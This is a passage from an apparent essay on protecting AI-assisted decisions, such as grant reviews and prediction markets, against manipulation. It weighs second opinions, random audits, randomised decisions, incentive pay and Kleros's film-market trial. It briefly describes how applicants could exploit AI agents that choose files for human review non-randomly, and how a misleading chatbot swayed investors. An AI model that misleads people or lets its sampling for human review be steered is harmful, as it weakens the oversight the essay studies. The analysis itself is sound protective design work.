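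The AI was right in 77 per cent of these cases, so the method was easily the more accurate one. But a manipulator cares only about his own case, where he has made the AI wrong, and the more accurate method might help him more there. The AI's errors were ordinary ones on cases that people also found hard, so the result could be different for a distortion that is obvious to humans. The method also needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

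Agudo and colleagues likewise suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between people and AI. The value of persuasion then depends on how the votes combine. In the earlier example, an applicant expected to make €17,000 by spending €8,000 on a 25 per cent chance of winning over one official. If two officials must both agree, and he has to spend €8,000 on persuading each separately, his chance drops to about 6 per cent and he expects to lose €9,750. If either official can approve the application alone, his chance rises to about 44 per cent and he expects to make €27,750. La Caixa's reviewers work this way, since either can rescue a flagged proposal. If the same argument would win over both officials or neither, the second official adds little protection.

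A second opinion can also come from another AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found in experiments that second opinions made people less likely to follow an AI's advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. It made little difference whether people thought the second opinion came from a person or a machine. For an institution that fears manipulation, the source of the evidence probably matters more than these results suggest. A second model that reads the same doctored application may be misled in the same way, and Liu and Sinchaisri showed that an adviser can offset an opinion it can predict. A call to a former collaborator avoids both problems, although nobody seems to have measured how much such calls discourage applicants from cheating.

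### Checking a random sample

Officials can't check every file, but they can check some at random. If reviewers check one file in ten, recognise every fake and refuse the grant, the applicant who expects to make €30,000 by distorting a binding recommendation still expects to make €26,000, the same as when an official followed the recommendation nine times in ten. To deter him, they would also have to impose a penalty of €260,000. If they checked half of the files, a penalty of €20,000 would be enough.

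*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by what a cheat loses when caught. In the paper's example, a rejected applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport his assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught would leave him 2 worse off than acceptance. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, lying has an expected cost of 0.3, so he lies. At 40 per cent the expected cost is 1.0, so he earns the credential. The two options cost the same at 20 per cent. Checks can therefore encourage honest work, whereas simply giving the recommendation less weight discourages it.

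Checks sometimes accuse honest people, so more checking isn't always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that society does best with just enough checking to deter gaming. They also find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer few checks and harsh penalties, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer more checks and milder penalties.

Reviewers can announce their policy in advance without losing much. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) compares audit probabilities fixed in advance with probabilities the institution sets after reading all the reports, and finds no advantage in waiting under its main assumption. But a small sample will probably miss rare fraud. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of cases are bad, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at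 least one failure. If one case in a hundred is bad, 17 audits have only a 16 per cent chance, and reaching 99 per cent takes 459.

Random checks can also keep the official honest. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a system in which a first reviewer flags suspect answers for an expensive judge, and the judge also examines a random sample of the others. The system draws the sample after the first reviewer has decided, and a missed error can count against both the reviewer and whoever produced the answer. An official under this system could no longer avoid trouble by approving everything. In Iakovlev's model, too, a small chance that a person will decide can change what people report to a rule.

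The institution should not let the AI make the random selection of files for human review. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) studies AI agents told to send 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of requests to human review at random, regardless of content. As the title indicates, agents that see similar inputs are bad at making such choices independently. An applicant might learn which wording keeps a file out of the sample. Using a random number from outside the system to select files prevents this.

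These arguments are mostly theoretical. There is little direct evidence on how many applicants stop gaming an AI panel when they learn that a person will check some of the files.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

The decision itself can be randomised as well as the review. If every option has some chance of being chosen, and the organiser divides scores by the chance of selection, a forecaster with no preference among the options has no reason to steer the decision, but someone who wants a particular option still does. If an official follows the recommendation 95 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, our applicant's profit falls only from €30,000 to €28,000.

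The gatekeeper essay proposes a different use of chance, to correct decision selection bias. The market would decide most cases and chance would decide the rest, and the organiser would let trades stand only in the cases decided by chance. Suppose the market decides 80 per cent of cases and a coin decides the others. The consultant's trades then stand in only one case in ten, when the coin favours the proposal, so the expected cost of holding up the price drops from $400,000 to $40,000. The organiser would have to multiply the payouts by ten to restore the original cost.

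The closest experimental evidence comes from Teschner and colleagues' urn markets, but those used much more randomness than theory requires.

### Reasons, contact and pay

Unlike the Polish job centres, an institution could ask people to justify accepting advice as well as rejecting it, so that accepting it is no longer easier than rejecting it. The study of eye specialists cites earlier research in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they had to justify them.

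Scrutiny can also make people reject good advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed an AI's recommendations less when the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on it. The difference was as large as if the unobserved workers had overruled 14 per cent of the recommendations they accepted. A cut of that size would reduce our applicant's profit from €30,000 to €24,400, but honest applicants would also lose some of the benefit of a good recommendation. Requiring written reasons does even less against persuasion, because the official can copy them from a one-sided AI report.

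An institution can directly limit applicants' chances to persuade an official by keeping the official's name secret, assigning cases at random or forbidding private calls. These limits don't stop an applicant from putting the same false claims in the application, and they may cut the official off from true information that the panel lacks. Putting every contact on record and letting opponents answer, as in a court hearing, loses less of that information but takes longer. No experiment appears to have compared such rules for officials who review AI recommendations.

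Paying officials by results gives them a reason to check recommendations and makes them more expensive to bribe, but it doesn't make them better at spotting deceit. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a misleading chatbot swayed even people who earned more for choosing well. Results may also take years to appear. Officials who lose money on failures but nothing on missed successes will probably reject too much.

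### Betting on a trusted person's verdict

Another approach has a person judge only some of the cases. *Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment* explains it with a teacher who grades only 100 of 1,000 assignments, while AI models predict her grades for the rest. In the market version, traders bet on what a trusted person would conclude about each case, and that person then judges a sample. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* reports that Buterin has suggested a similar open market for AI, in which developers would enter competing models, anyone could trigger a spot check, and a human jury would evaluate the result.

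Kleros, a company whose online court uses randomly selected jurors, tried the market version with films in March 2026. Kleros's *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* explains that traders forecast how its technology chief, Clément Lesaege, would rate each of 16 films. He would watch only five: the three with the highest forecasts, one drawn at random and one of his own choosing. Traders would neither gain nor lose money on bets on the other 11. The ratings are percentiles, so a score of 76 means that he preferred the film to 76 per cent of those he had rated. *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) reports the results of the experiment, in which 113 people traded.

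| Film | How it was selected | Market's forecast | His rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Angry Men | Top three | 71 | 27 |
| Alien | Top three | 70 | 23 |
| Bacurau | Top three | 67 | 30 |
| Judge Dredd | Random draw | 54 | 37 |
| Demolition Man | His choice | 61 | 76 |

The market's forecasts were off by 32 points on average. Kleros points out that this was better than Criticker, a film-rating site, which was off by 38, and ChatGPT with only public information, which was off by about 42. But ChatGPT with access to Lesaege's history was off by 19, and forecasting 50 for every film would have given an average error of only 22. The three films with the market's highest forecasts were also the three Lesaege liked least of the five.

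Five films are too few to conclude that the method doesn't work. Kleros suggests that Lesaege mostly watches and remembers films he expects to like, which makes it harder for a new one to reach a high percentile. The highest of 16 uncertain forecasts also tends to be an overestimate. The film Lesaege chose himself was the only one he rated above 50, which is mild evidence in favor of human discretion, though he presumably knew more about his taste than the traders did.

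The small sample also lowers the expected cost of manipulation. Suppose a trader who distorted one film's price would lose $100 on average if Lesaege were certain to rate the film. With a 5-in-16 chance of a rating, the expected loss is about $31. A trader who would gain $50 from the distortion would then go ahead, unless the organiser multiplied the payouts by 3.2 to restore the $100 expected loss.

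The chance of being rated wasn't the same for every film. A trader who pushed a film into the top three made certain that Lesaege would rate it, and so faced the full $100 loss. A trader who pushed a film out of the top three left it among the 13 remaining films, of which one would be drawn at random and Lesaege would choose another. If he were equally likely to choose any of them, the chance of a rating would be 2 in 13, and the expected loss about $15. In a grants competition with these rules, an applicant would risk a much smaller expected loss by pushing a rival's forecast down than by pushing their own up. The judge's own choice offers some protection, because he can pick a case that he thinks the market has underrated. However, *Movie Score Predictions* says Lesaege was allowed to use the market's forecasts as advice, so a distorted price could also mislead him about which film to choose.

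Nobody had an obvious stake in which films Lesaege watched, so the trial tested forecasting but provided little evidence about resistance to manipulation. The stakes will be larger in a funding round for open-source software, which Kleros reports has approved $350,000 for a scheme in which people predict how expert judges would value each project. A project's supporters could try to distort those predictions or win over the judges. Because traders are trying to guess what the judges think, visibly winning them over would also raise the price of the project's contracts, and a supporter who had bought contracts beforehand could profit from both the grant and the bet.
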